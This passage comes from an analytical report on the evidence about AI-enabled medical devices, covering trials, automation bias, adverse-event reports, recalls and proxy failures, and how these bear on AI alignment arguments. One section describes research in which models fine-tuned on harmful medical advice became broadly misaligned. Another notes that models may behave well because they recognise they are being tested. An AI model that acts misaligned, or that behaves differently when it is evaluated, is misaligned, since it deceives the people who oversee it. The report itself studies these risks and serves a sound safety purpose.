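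If UpDoc runs on such a model, the model could have both properties without the product using them. Innolitics reads the public record as describing fixed connections to glucose meters, patient records and similar services, not a model that chooses its own tools or browses the web. If that reading is right, the model can affect the world through the facts it passes to the Clinical Service and the words it produces for the patient. Neither would let it copy itself or acquire resources, however much knowledge of the world it contained.

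The assistant's narrowness then comes from the surrounding software and lasts only while that software stays in place. A company could let its assistant order test strips or message the pharmacy by adding tools, without training a new model. A company whose product was a bleed detector would have to build an entirely different system to do those things.

A general model also makes testing harder. Users can try to persuade it to abandon its role, and FDA's proposed benchmarks include such attempts. The International AI Safety Report found that models can distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, so a language model could conceivably behave well because it has recognised a test, which a bleed detector can't do.

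The device maker may not control when the model changes. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA is asking how device makers should detect updates by the model's supplier. Makers can fix a version by contract and can rerun their tests. FDA also suggests that model developers could voluntarily give it confidential files on training data, known failures and safeguards. Hall Render stresses that such a file would not clear the model for any medical use. The device maker would still have to show that its product is safe.

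### Training on bad medical advice

A narrow flaw in medical training data can change a general model's behaviour far beyond medicine. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on thousands of health questions paired with plausible but harmful answers. They also made similar datasets of risky financial advice and encouragement to do dangerous sports.

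The team then asked the models open-ended questions on other subjects, such as what they would do as ruler of the world. A separate language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. To exclude gibberish, the team counted an answer as misaligned only if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Across the three kinds of training data, up to 40 percent of answers were misaligned, and about 99 percent were coherent. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

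This is called emergent misalignment because none of the training examples were about ruling the world. OpenAI researchers also found it in GPT-4o after training the model on incorrect advice about health and other subjects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they linked it to an internal pattern that is also active when the model processes the words of morally dubious characters. The harmful answers may have taught the model more about what sort of character to play than about medicine. The researchers largely reversed the change by training the model on a few hundred good examples.

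People deliberately made the training data in these experiments harmful. A device maker's training data would contain some mistakes but is unlikely to contain thousands of consistently dangerous answers, and UpDoc may not have trained its models further. The misaligned models only wrote text, and a violent answer to a hypothetical question is not a plan. The rates of misaligned answers don't predict how often a medical product would harm someone.

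A fixed clinical core would limit part of the risk. If UpDoc's conversation model became misaligned in this way, it still couldn't change the dosing rule or exceed the clinician's maximum dose, but it could pass on false information. For example, the plan requires the app to lock if a patient reports feeling faint. If the model recorded no symptoms, the Clinical Service would correctly calculate the next dose from an incomplete record, when the app should have locked.

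The core has no control over ordinary conversation either. The model could tell the same patient, without changing any number, that fainting is normal with insulin and not worth a call to the doctor. Preventing that would require either a second check on everything the model tells patients or restricting the conversation to sentences that people wrote beforehand. UpDoc's public files don't describe either safeguard.

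Tests that cover only insulin dosing could also miss the problem, since a model may answer dosing questions well and behave badly elsewhere. If the fault came from the supplier's model, it could affect every product built on that version at once, including note-taking tools and chatbots that have no clinical core.

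## Trials of clinicians working with the devices

FDA accepted that ContaCT would miss some strokes because a radiologist reads every scan anyway. Most AI-enabled devices similarly depend on a clinician to catch the errors that matter. Only studies of clinicians using the software, rather than tests of the software alone, can show whether clinicians catch these errors and whether patients get better care, and few devices have such studies.

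### How many devices have a trial

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, looked for trials of every device on FDA's list as of 5 December 2025. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices, or 2.5 percent, to a registered prospective trial, which enrols patients and follows them forward in time. Twelve devices had posted results and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main outcome matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or readmission to hospital. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy. In radiology, they found trials for three of 1,059 devices.

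The team used a program to collect trial registration numbers from FDA's 510(k) summary pages, then looked for papers that cited those numbers. It also searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for device names with words such as "mortality" and "readmission". This method can miss trials that FDA's pages don't mention, such as one a hospital started after clearance, and trials in registries other than ClinicalTrials.gov. Some FDA pages were also not available in full. The count may be too high in one respect, because the review's table classes four of the 34 trials as retrospective. More trials exist than the review found, but its count shows how little evidence a hospital could trace from FDA's pages.

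A few devices have much better evidence than the rest. *Effectiveness of the GI Genius Computer-Aided Detection System Versus Standard Colonoscopy* combines seven randomised trials, with 9,639 patients, of software that flags suspected polyps during a colonoscopy. Doctors who used it found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 12 percent more patients. But rates of advanced adenomas, the more worrying kind, were nearly identical in the three trials that reported them, so the evidence may not settle whether fewer patients will get cancer.

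Trials also leave out patients whom hospitals will treat. Of the cardiovascular trials that Abulibdeh and colleagues found, 42 percent excluded pregnant women, and almost all the trials excluded children. In *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that buyers should ask the maker what the trial's main outcome was and who was excluded.

### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

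Sweden normally has two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether software could identify the mammograms that need only one. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening* that a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, and the radiologist saw the marks after a first look without them.

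Radiologists decided which women to recall for more tests, but they had instructions to recall the 1 percent with the highest scores unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, so the software influenced that decision too. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each examination without AI. The same radiologists worked on both groups, and each rolled a die before a session to decide which group's images to read.

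*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI software. Radiologists found 338 cancers with the software and 262 without it. With the software, they needed 44.2 percent fewer readings, and the rate of false alarms was about the same.

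Finding more cancers isn't always a benefit, because some would never have harmed the patient. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. These tend to be more aggressive. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

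The researchers set out to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent in interval cancers. The confidence interval does rule that out, but it doesn't establish a decrease. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "fewer missed cancer cases" based on 82 interval cancers with AI support and 93 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

Sensitivity rose from 73.8 to 80.5 percent, which is stronger evidence of a difference between the groups but harder to interpret. The trial counts a cancer as missed if it appears as an interval cancer:

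with software: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without software: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

Most of the gain comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 11. Many of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and some might never have caused symptoms. Most of the extra invasive ones were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The number of lowest-grade cancers that stay inside the milk ducts did not increase, which is somewhat reassuring. The published results don't include deaths from breast cancer.

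MASAI is good evidence that this software can replace the second reader for most women, at least in a unit like the one in Malmö, which read all the images and where 12 of the 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 cases a year. At least one radiologist read every examination, so the trial didn't test what happens when nobody reads the normal mammograms, as Vara's certificate now allows.

### Faster alerts and slow hospitals

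Viz.ai's stroke alert, which FDA authorized as ContaCT, has been on the market since 2018. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*, Martinez-Gutierrez, Kim and colleagues (2023) switched it on at four Houston-area hospitals one after another, in random order except that the academic hospital went last. The software sent alerts to the stroke team's phones, and doctors checked the images and decided on treatment. All 243 patients in the trial had a clot removed through a catheter. With the alerts, the procedure began 11.2 minutes sooner after patients arrived at the hospital (95 percent confidence interval 4.2 to 18.2).

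In ContaCT's authorization file, the software's alert was 51 minutes faster than the radiologist's call. The 11-minute gain in the trial is unsurprisingly smaller, because staff still have to assemble a team and move the patient before they can start treatment. The AI may not account for all of that gain, because the same app gave staff the images and a group chat, which a hospital could have without any algorithm. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues also suggest that staff may have worked faster because their coworkers could see the alert.

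The trial was too small to show whether patients recovered better. After 90 days, 42 percent of patients treated with the alerts on were living independently, compared with 32 percent of those treated before, but the adjusted odds ratio of 1.3 had a confidence interval from 0.42 to 4.0. The death rate fell from 31 to 13 percent. That drop seems far too large to be explained by 11 minutes, and the researchers had no clear explanation for it. The trial also couldn't count patients whose blockage both the software and the doctors missed, because those patients never had the procedure.

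*CATalyze-AI* compared 265 patients treated before or after two smaller hospitals installed a different stroke program, from Methinks. Its main measure, the time from arrival to requesting a transfer, showed no clear change, but the time from scan to request fell by about seven minutes.

In a much larger trial, reordering the queue did not benefit patients. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) covers 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors requested at five English hospital trusts. A program called qXR marked suspected abnormalities on every X-ray. On randomly chosen days, it also alerted staff to suspicious X-rays so that they could report those first. Radiologists and reporting radiographers wrote the reports, and clinicians decided who needed a CT scan.

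The median wait for a report was 34 hours on days with prioritisation and 47 hours on days without. The median time to a CT scan was 53 days with or without it, and the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis was 44 days with prioritisation and 46 without, a difference well within chance. AuntMinnie's *Chest x-ray AI triage makes a difference in lung cancer CT routing* reported interim results of 27 days to CT with prioritisation and 32 without, but the full trial didn't confirm that improvement.

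Woznitza and colleagues think the hospitals lacked the capacity to act on the earlier reports. A triage flag can put a patient first in the queue for a report without making the next test available any sooner. In a previous study by members of the same team, radiographers reported X-rays immediately and could send patients for a CT scan the same day. The median time to diagnosis fell from 63 to 32 days, though that study included only 49 lung cancers.

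### A stethoscope that doctors rarely used

In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 British general practices either to receive AI stethoscopes or to carry on as usual. The stethoscope recorded 15 seconds of heart sounds and electrical signals. Three algorithms then gave yes-or-no results for a weakly pumping heart, an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, and valve disease. Under the trial's published protocol, clinicians decided when to use the stethoscope and what to do about a result.

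Practices with the stethoscope diagnosed no more heart failure than practices without it. The ratio of the two rates was 0.94 (confidence interval 0.86 to 1.02). Clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the stethoscope, fewer than two for every 100 registered patients, and used it less over time.

Early news reports had been much more favourable. *Waiting for the details* (StatsChat, 2026), by the biostatistician Thomas Lumley, explains that they relied on a comparison of patients examined with the device and similar patients at the other practices. Heart failure was detected 2.33 times as often in the examined group. But randomisation doesn't protect that comparison from bias, since doctors may have picked patients they already suspected of having heart disease. The device could still be useful to doctors who use it, but the trial shows that giving it to a practice isn't enough.

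*The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* describes a more successful trial of 120 primary care teams and 22,641 patients. Teams that had AI-read electrocardiograms diagnosed a weakly pumping heart in 2.1 percent of patients, compared with 1.6 percent under usual care.

### When the software is wrong

The MASAI radiologists could see the risk score as they read the images. According to Medical Device Network, the researchers wanted this to create a "beneficial bias", making radiologists more alert to cancer in high-risk images and less prone to false alarms in low-risk ones. This bias could do harm when the score is wrong.

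Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured how much. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, the researchers had deliberately made 12 wrong. RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) gives the size of each group:

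| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years of practice, and they still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so these figures may overstate the harm, as part of each gap may come from the help that correct suggestions gave. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also cautions against applying the numbers directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

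A 2026 experiment by Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham avoids both problems. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that ten readers interpreted the same 60 cases twice, first alone and six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. The researchers included many cases that the tool got wrong. On the 14 cancers it missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent alone to 39 percent with the tool. Eye-tracking cameras showed that the readers also looked slightly less closely at these images when using the tool.

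False alarms did not do the same damage. On the 14 normal mammograms that the tool marked, readers correctly cleared 39 percent with its help and 21 percent without it. A mark gives the reader a specific spot to examine and dismiss, whereas nothing on the screen prompts a second look when the tool misses a cancer.

Experience may protect readers from the software's false alarms more than from its misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, nine readers judged brain scans with and without real detection software. When the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 percent. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63 percent.

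A clinician can also interpret an image correctly and still follow bad advice about what to do. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainee doctors on simulated breast-imaging cases with wrong AI estimates. In 19.4 percent of the cases they had categorised correctly, the trainees still changed the patient's management to fit the estimate, which a study that scored only their categories would have missed.

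### Attempts at a remedy

Hospitals could ask clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the software's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* recorded people's readings of X-rays before and after AI feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points overall and by 9.6 points among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4 points overall. These losses are much smaller than the ones in mammography, but the images and participants were also different, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of answering first. A first reading also takes time, which reduces the savings that hospitals buy the software for.

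*Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples with help from a biased AI system. Warnings about the system's errors reduced how much of its bias participants picked up. The disease, the samples and the system were all fictitious. A warning may also have less effect on a radiologist who sees it on every scan and finds that the software is usually right.

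### How much protection review gives

These experiments support the argument that human review protects patients less than device labels suggest. Even when a label requires a clinician to read every scan, the software can influence that reading. In the Nottingham experiment, readers using the tool missed 61 of every 100 cancers that it overlooked, compared with the 29 they would have missed on their own.

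The reply is that trials of the whole team already include such errors. If the MASAI radiologists paid too little attention to low-risk mammograms, the resulting misses are among the 82 interval cancers, and the group did at least about as well as the one with two readers. An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose 100 women have cancer, and the software marks 90 of the cancers and misses ten:

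| | Cancers | Found by radiologists alone | Found with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software marks the cancer | 90 | 67 | 75 |
| Software misses the cancer | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 79 |

The radiologists find five more cancers with the software, even though they have become worse at catching its mistakes, so the hospital would be right to use it. But a new scanner might make the software miss 40 cancers instead of ten. If the rates in each row stayed the same, radiologists would then find only 66 of the 100 cancers, fewer than they would find without the software, and the earlier trial would not reveal this.

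LungIMPACT, the chest X-ray trial, gives some evidence of how clinicians check the software in ordinary work. Of the 558 people who turned out to have lung cancer, 55 had X-rays that the software classed as normal, and human readers reported some abnormality in 22 of those. In another 53 cases, the software found an abnormality and the human reader didn't. The median time to diagnosis in those cases was 106 days, compared with 38 when both found an abnormality. Human readers therefore sometimes corrected the software and sometimes overruled it when it might have helped. These numbers don't measure automation bias, because some of the X-rays may have shown no visible cancer, and the abnormality reported may not have been the cancer.

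Clinician review therefore provides some protection against device errors, but less against missed findings than against false alarms. The argument from whole-team trials is convincing for MASAI's software in settings like MASAI's, but most devices have had no such trial. For those devices, having a clinician involved is a reason to expect some protection, though nobody has measured how much.

These experiments also qualify Carlsmith's point that harm from systems that don't seek power is easier to contain because they won't resist correction. The software didn't resist correction, but some errors still went uncorrected because readers looked less closely.

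### What the trials could not detect

Even a large trial can miss a rare failure. If a particular failure affects none of n patients, the trial can rule out only rates above about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. For the 103 stroke patients treated with the alerts on, that limit is nearly 3 percent. The software group in MASAI had 53,043 women, but a failure that affects one woman in 100,000 would have had a 59 percent chance of not occurring in that group.

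Slow changes in skill are hard to detect for a different reason. MASAI enrolled women for about 20 months, and its radiologists worked in both groups. If using the software had made them worse at reading without it, the comparison group's results would have worsened too, making the software look better. LungIMPACT had a similar limitation because readers saw the software's marks every day of the trial. Measuring a loss of skill would require testing clinicians without the software after they had used it for years.

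Hospitals may also use a device differently than a trial did. In MASAI, only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read an examination alone, and they looked at the image before seeing any of the device's marks. A short-staffed hospital might drop both rules and still cite the trial. LungIMPACT used one version of its software throughout, but a hospital may receive several updates in the same period.

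## Records of devices in use, including failures

Once a device is on sale, most public evidence about it comes from insurance bills, adverse-event reports and recall notices. People file these records for other purposes, so the records cover only part of what happens. But they can reveal failures too rare for a trial to detect, and they give some idea of which devices clinicians use.

### Which devices people use

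US insurers pay for medical services by code, and some codes are specific to AI software. Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims*, searched 11 billion claims from January 2018 to June 2023 for these codes. Only devices that assess coronary artery disease and devices that diagnose diabetic retinopathy had more than 10,000 claims each.

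The main coronary product uses a CT scan to estimate how much a narrowed artery restricts blood flow to the heart. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Software Among Commercially Insured Populations*, found that this service made up 75 percent of billed AI use among about 16 million privately insured adults from 2018 to 2023. Only 8,272 of those adults, about one in 1,900, had any billed AI service. Use grew from 335 services in 2018 to 6,939 in 2023.

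Medicare's records show a similar concentration. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicare* (Zink, Boone and colleagues, 2024) reports that growth in the coronary service was concentrated among well-resourced hospitals and clinicians. The ranking of services can change quickly. Manatt's *AI-Enabled Care Is on the Rise for Medicare Beneficiaries* reports that software for detecting heart dysfunction from an electrocardiogram got its billing code only in January 2023, but was the second most used AI service in Medicare for 2018–2023. Payment is also uncertain, since Medicare paid only about a third of radiologists' claims for AI software, according to AuntMinnie's *Medicare pays about one-third of radiology SaaS AI claims*.

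These studies show that a few products account for most billed use, which may be a small part of all use. A hospital that subscribes to a triage program usually doesn't bill each patient for it, and nobody bills separately for the noise reduction inside a CT scanner. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* reports that Duke Health manages more than 100 algorithms, many of them for tasks such as summarising notes. Without a count of total use, nobody can calculate a failure rate from the number of failures.

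### What the adverse-event reports contain

Manufacturers must report to FDA any death or serious injury that their device may have contributed to, and any malfunction that would be likely to cause one if it happened again. FDA publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) searched MAUDE for 823 AI-enabled devices and found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Of these, 857 were for malfunctions, 84 for injuries and two for deaths.

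Two products account for 63 percent of the reports. One is a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes, and most of its 319 reports describe misidentifications. The other is a home blood glucose meter with 275 reports, mostly of wrong readings. Babic and colleagues write that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of reports. That seems too high, because the four largest product codes in their table account for 82 percent.

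The number of reports about a product can be a misleading measure of how dangerous it is. The coronary software that dominates the insurance claims also has the third-highest count, 101, which could reflect heavy use or careful reporting by the manufacturer. A remote monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both cases it had failed to send an emergency alert to the right person.

The categories are also unreliable. Both deaths involved users of the glucose meter, but nothing in either report indicated that the meter was responsible. One injury report concerned a patient who had a negative coronary analysis and later needed urgent treatment for severe chest pain. The company traced the false result to an analyst's mistake. Other reports listed user error as the cause, including one case in which the user had used expired test strips.

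Many reports also lack basic facts. None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 73 percent didn't indicate whether the person reporting was a health professional, compared with 43 percent of reports on medical devices in general. These gaps make it hard to investigate a model that might work well in one hospital and badly in another.

Some failures are visible only across many patients, so a report about one patient can't show them. If software gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease and the patient turns out to be healthy, the estimate may still have been sound. But if only 30 of 100 patients given that estimate have the disease, the software is badly calibrated, and a clinician who sees one patient at a time might never notice. Babic and colleagues propose that makers send FDA quarterly updates on changes in training data and in the conditions where hospitals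 use the software.

More reports have accumulated since then, but they have much the same limits. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, counts at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on FDA's AI list. Only 115, about 8 percent, mention software, algorithms or programming. In the others, the problem may have had nothing to do with AI, or the person reporting it may not have known that it did.

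*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) summarises an earlier analysis of 266 reports, which found that 16 percent described actual harm. Problems with input data contributed to 82 percent of the events. More than half of the harmful events involved extra X-ray exposure, for example because a mammography machine stopped partway through a scan. Mistakes in using a device made up only 7 percent of events, but were about four times as likely to hurt someone as faults in the device.

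### Recalls

In a recall, a maker corrects or removes a product that may be faulty or break the law. For software, this is often just an update. Windecker and colleagues (2025) found in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* that makers had recalled 43 of 903 AI-enabled devices, or 4.8 percent. Half of these recalls came within 1.2 years of authorization.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recall events involving 60 of them. The makers attributed 109 of these events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function. About 43 percent of the events came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all 510(k) devices.

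The latest of these analyses, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), covers the same 43 recalled devices as Windecker and colleagues, so it isn't a new count. It linked the 903 devices to adverse-event reports in the United States and safety notices from 18 European countries. For the recalled devices, the most common problems were in how people used the device (12 devices), the software (11) and the output (10). These categories describe the reports and notices, which may concern a different fault from the one that led to the recall.

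Makers recalled 12.1 percent of products that combine software with hardware, but 2.1 percent of standalone programs. Part of the difference probably comes from pumps, cables and moving parts, which can fail without an error in the model. Standalone software may also fail in ways that attract less attention. For 22 of the 43 recalled devices, Ren and colleagues found no matching report or notice in either database, so a hospital that searched both would have found no warning.

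Devices with less clinical evidence seem to have more recalls. Lee and colleagues estimated that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation. Ren and colleagues found that makers had recalled 7.8 percent of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6 percent of those with one. *PROACTIVE-AI* (2026) also found more recalls per device where companies had reported no validation. The three studies draw on much the same devices and recalls, so their results overlap. None of them establishes that a clinical study would have prevented a particular fault, though a study before release could plausibly find some errors that would otherwise be discovered during patient care.

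### The surgical navigation reports

The most serious allegations concern TruDi, a system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. Its seller, Acclarent, added machine learning to it in 2021. Reuters found that FDA had received eight reports about TruDi in the roughly three years before the change and at least 100 since. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. In most of these cases, TruDi allegedly gave surgeons wrong information about where an instrument was inside the patient's head. One patient leaked cerebrospinal fluid, another had a punctured skull base, and two had strokes after damage to a major artery.

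Both stroke patients have sued, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One of them also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80 percent accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its owner, Integra LifeSciences, says there is no credible evidence of a causal connection between the injuries and TruDi or its AI. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, and a court order keeps some of the supporting records confidential.

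The rise from eight reports to 100 is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't measure the AI's effect. Surgeons may have used TruDi in far more operations after 2021, the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident, and lawsuits can prompt people to report older cases. A fair comparison would need the number of operations before and after the change.

Whether the AI contributed to an injury also depends on which part of the system failed. Acclarent said the AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses. Tracking an instrument is a separate task that navigation systems can do without machine learning, so the AI may have had no part in a tracking error. If the software labelled the anatomy wrongly, a correctly tracked instrument could still have appeared to be in a safe place. The public evidence shows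 that surgeons were using TruDi when patients were hurt, but not that TruDi or its AI caused the injuries.

### Signs of goals, concealment or resistance

Devices in these studies misidentified microbes, gave wrong glucose readings and failed to send alerts. A prenatal ultrasound program allegedly mislabeled parts of the fetus. Medtronic, which makes implanted heart monitors, reviewed 16 reports of missed abnormal rhythms or pauses and concluded that its device had missed only one. None of the failures described in the studies involved software that hid what it was doing or resisted correction.

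The closest case to a device pursuing a goal is an anonymous report about hospital software that calculates insulin doses. According to the report, the software lowered patients' glucose about twice as fast as other hospitals did, and several patients had bad outcomes, including one who died. The manufacturer could not confirm the events. If the report is accurate, the software may have followed its objective too aggressively. That would be a dangerous fault, but it wouldn't involve the software having an aim of its own or trying to keep clinicians from intervening.

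The lack of such cases is weak evidence by itself. Ren and colleagues used a coding system with categories for software, output and use but none for deception, and successful concealment would not lead to a report. The technical evidence from the authorization files is stronger. The records also show that more ordinary explanations were available for the failures people did notice.

### A proxy that stood in for need

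Software can do harm without pursuing a goal if its makers train it on the wrong target. The best-known medical case, from 2019, involved a commercial program that hospitals and insurers used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The program was not an FDA-authorized device. Its makers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but they trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost.

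Cost is a convenient proxy, because insurers already record it and sick people generally cost more. But it also depends on how easily people can get care. For example, two patients might each have four chronic illnesses, but one sees doctors often and costs $8,000 a year, while the other has trouble getting appointments and costs $5,000. A program that selects everyone with an expected cost above $7,000 will choose only the first. Better predictions of cost won't fix this, because the prediction is already correct.

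Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues compared the program's scores with patients' health records in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). At the score where patients automatically qualified for extra care, Black patients had about 26 percent more chronic illnesses than white patients. The program did not use race as an input. It predicted costs fairly accurately for both groups, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. Selecting patients by health instead would have raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

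The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, and this version reduced the bias by 84 percent. The program did nothing to prevent the change. The change was delayed because nobody had compared the scores with a direct measure of illness.

### Performance that falls in a new place or time

A model trained on the right target can still fail when conditions change. Babic and colleagues distinguish two such changes. In covariate shift, the patient population changes, for example when a model developed on younger men is used on older men. In concept drift, the relationship between the inputs and the outcome changes, so the same measurements no longer imply the same risk.

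The company Epic sold a model that used hospital records to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was not an FDA-authorized device either, though hundreds of US hospitals had it. Wong, Otles and colleagues tested it at a Michigan hospital in *External validation of a widely implemented proprietary sepsis prediction model in hospitalized patients* (2021). The model's AUC was 0.63, well below the figures of up to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the threshold the hospital used, the model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis while sending alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients. Differences in how the evaluations defined sepsis and its onset may explain part of the gap, but a hospital that relied on Epic's figures would have expected the model to perform much better.

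The COVID-19 pandemic then changed the mix of patients at many hospitals at once. In a study of 24 hospitals, Wong and other colleagues found that the share of patients who triggered a sepsis alert more than doubled in the weeks after the first COVID-19 admissions. COVID-19 can cause fever and fast breathing, which are also signs of bacterial sepsis, so measurements that had once suggested sepsis were now often caused by COVID-19.

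Performance can also decline without such an obvious cause. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a model used nationwide by the US Veterans Health Administration, whose false positives increased over time while the share of correct alerts fell. They also cite research on kidney injury in which updating a model improved its performance. However, retraining can create the feedback problem described earlier.

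Hospitals could catch some of this decline by regularly comparing outputs with diagnoses. Where radiologists still read every image, they can collect cases in which they disagreed with the software. When software reports normal X-rays without a radiologist, there are no such disagreements to collect. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) therefore suggests that radiologists read a random selection of these X-rays. Few users may be ready for this work. According to *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations* (2025), only 29 percent of AI device users surveyed by the European Society of Radiology considered themselves familiar with the rules on devices and monitoring. FDA's capacity has also shrunk. Reuters reported that one of its main units for testing AI lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists in early 2025.

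### Alignment problems or engineering faults

The cost program was misaligned in the sense that its training objective differed from what people wanted, as in Russell's cancer example. Epic's model illustrates another concern of alignment researchers, that a system can behave acceptably in the conditions its makers know and badly in others. On this view, the medical cases are useful evidence about catastrophe scenarios because they show how competent organisations can choose a bad objective and leave it in use for years.

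One can also call these failures ordinary engineering faults, since engineers have long dealt with badly chosen measures and equipment that fails outside tested conditions. The familiar remedies are to choose a better target, test locally and keep checking. Sebin and Karaman Sebin treat such failures as faults in a whole clinical system, where staff, workload and procedures can stop an error or make it worse. Calling them alignment problems might suggest that the software has intentions and lead a hospital to overlook an understaffed clinic or a faulty data connection.

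Much of this disagreement is about terminology, since both descriptions fit the cost program and neither changes how to repair it. The disagreement matters more for what people infer about future systems. The medical cases support the premise that people specify objectives badly, but they provide no evidence that a system with a bad objective will seek power. These programs could not plan, and correcting the cost program only required someone to find the error and retrain the program.

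### Reach without coordination

Catastrophe scenarios usually involve a system that can affect much of the world. Some medical software comes close in the number of people it affects. Obermeyer and colleagues cite industry estimates that the cost program and similar tools are applied to about 200 million Americans a year. Lee and colleagues studied recalls, and those for diagnostic or measurement errors covered 935,063 units. A unit could be anything from a machine to a test kit, so this isn't a count of patients, but it shows how widely one fault can spread.

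When hospitals share software, one fault can affect all of them at once, even if the average number of affected hospitals is no higher. As an invented example, take 300 hospitals and assume that any update has a 5 percent chance of making a program miss a certain kind of bleed. If each hospital has a different program and the faults are independent, about 15 hospitals will have the fault after one round of updates, and it is almost impossible for all 300 to have it. If all 300 install the same update, the expected number is still 15, but there is a 5 percent chance that every hospital has the fault and a 95 percent chance that none does.

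Sharing also removes a way to notice the error, because a patient who gets a second opinion at another hospital may have the scan processed by the same faulty model. But once someone finds the fault, one correction can repair every copy, provided hospitals install it promptly. Lee and colleagues found that 59 percent of the recall events were still unresolved when their study ended.

Copies of the same software running in many hospitals differ from a single agent acting on a world scale. They don't exchange plans or divide up work, and a mistake in one hospital doesn't help a copy in another. The total harm could still be large, because it depends on how many patients the software affects and how long the error lasts. A fault that causes one extra missed diagnosis a month in each of 300 hospitals would cause 3,600 a year, but only 12 at each hospital.

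### Skill loss after colonoscopy software

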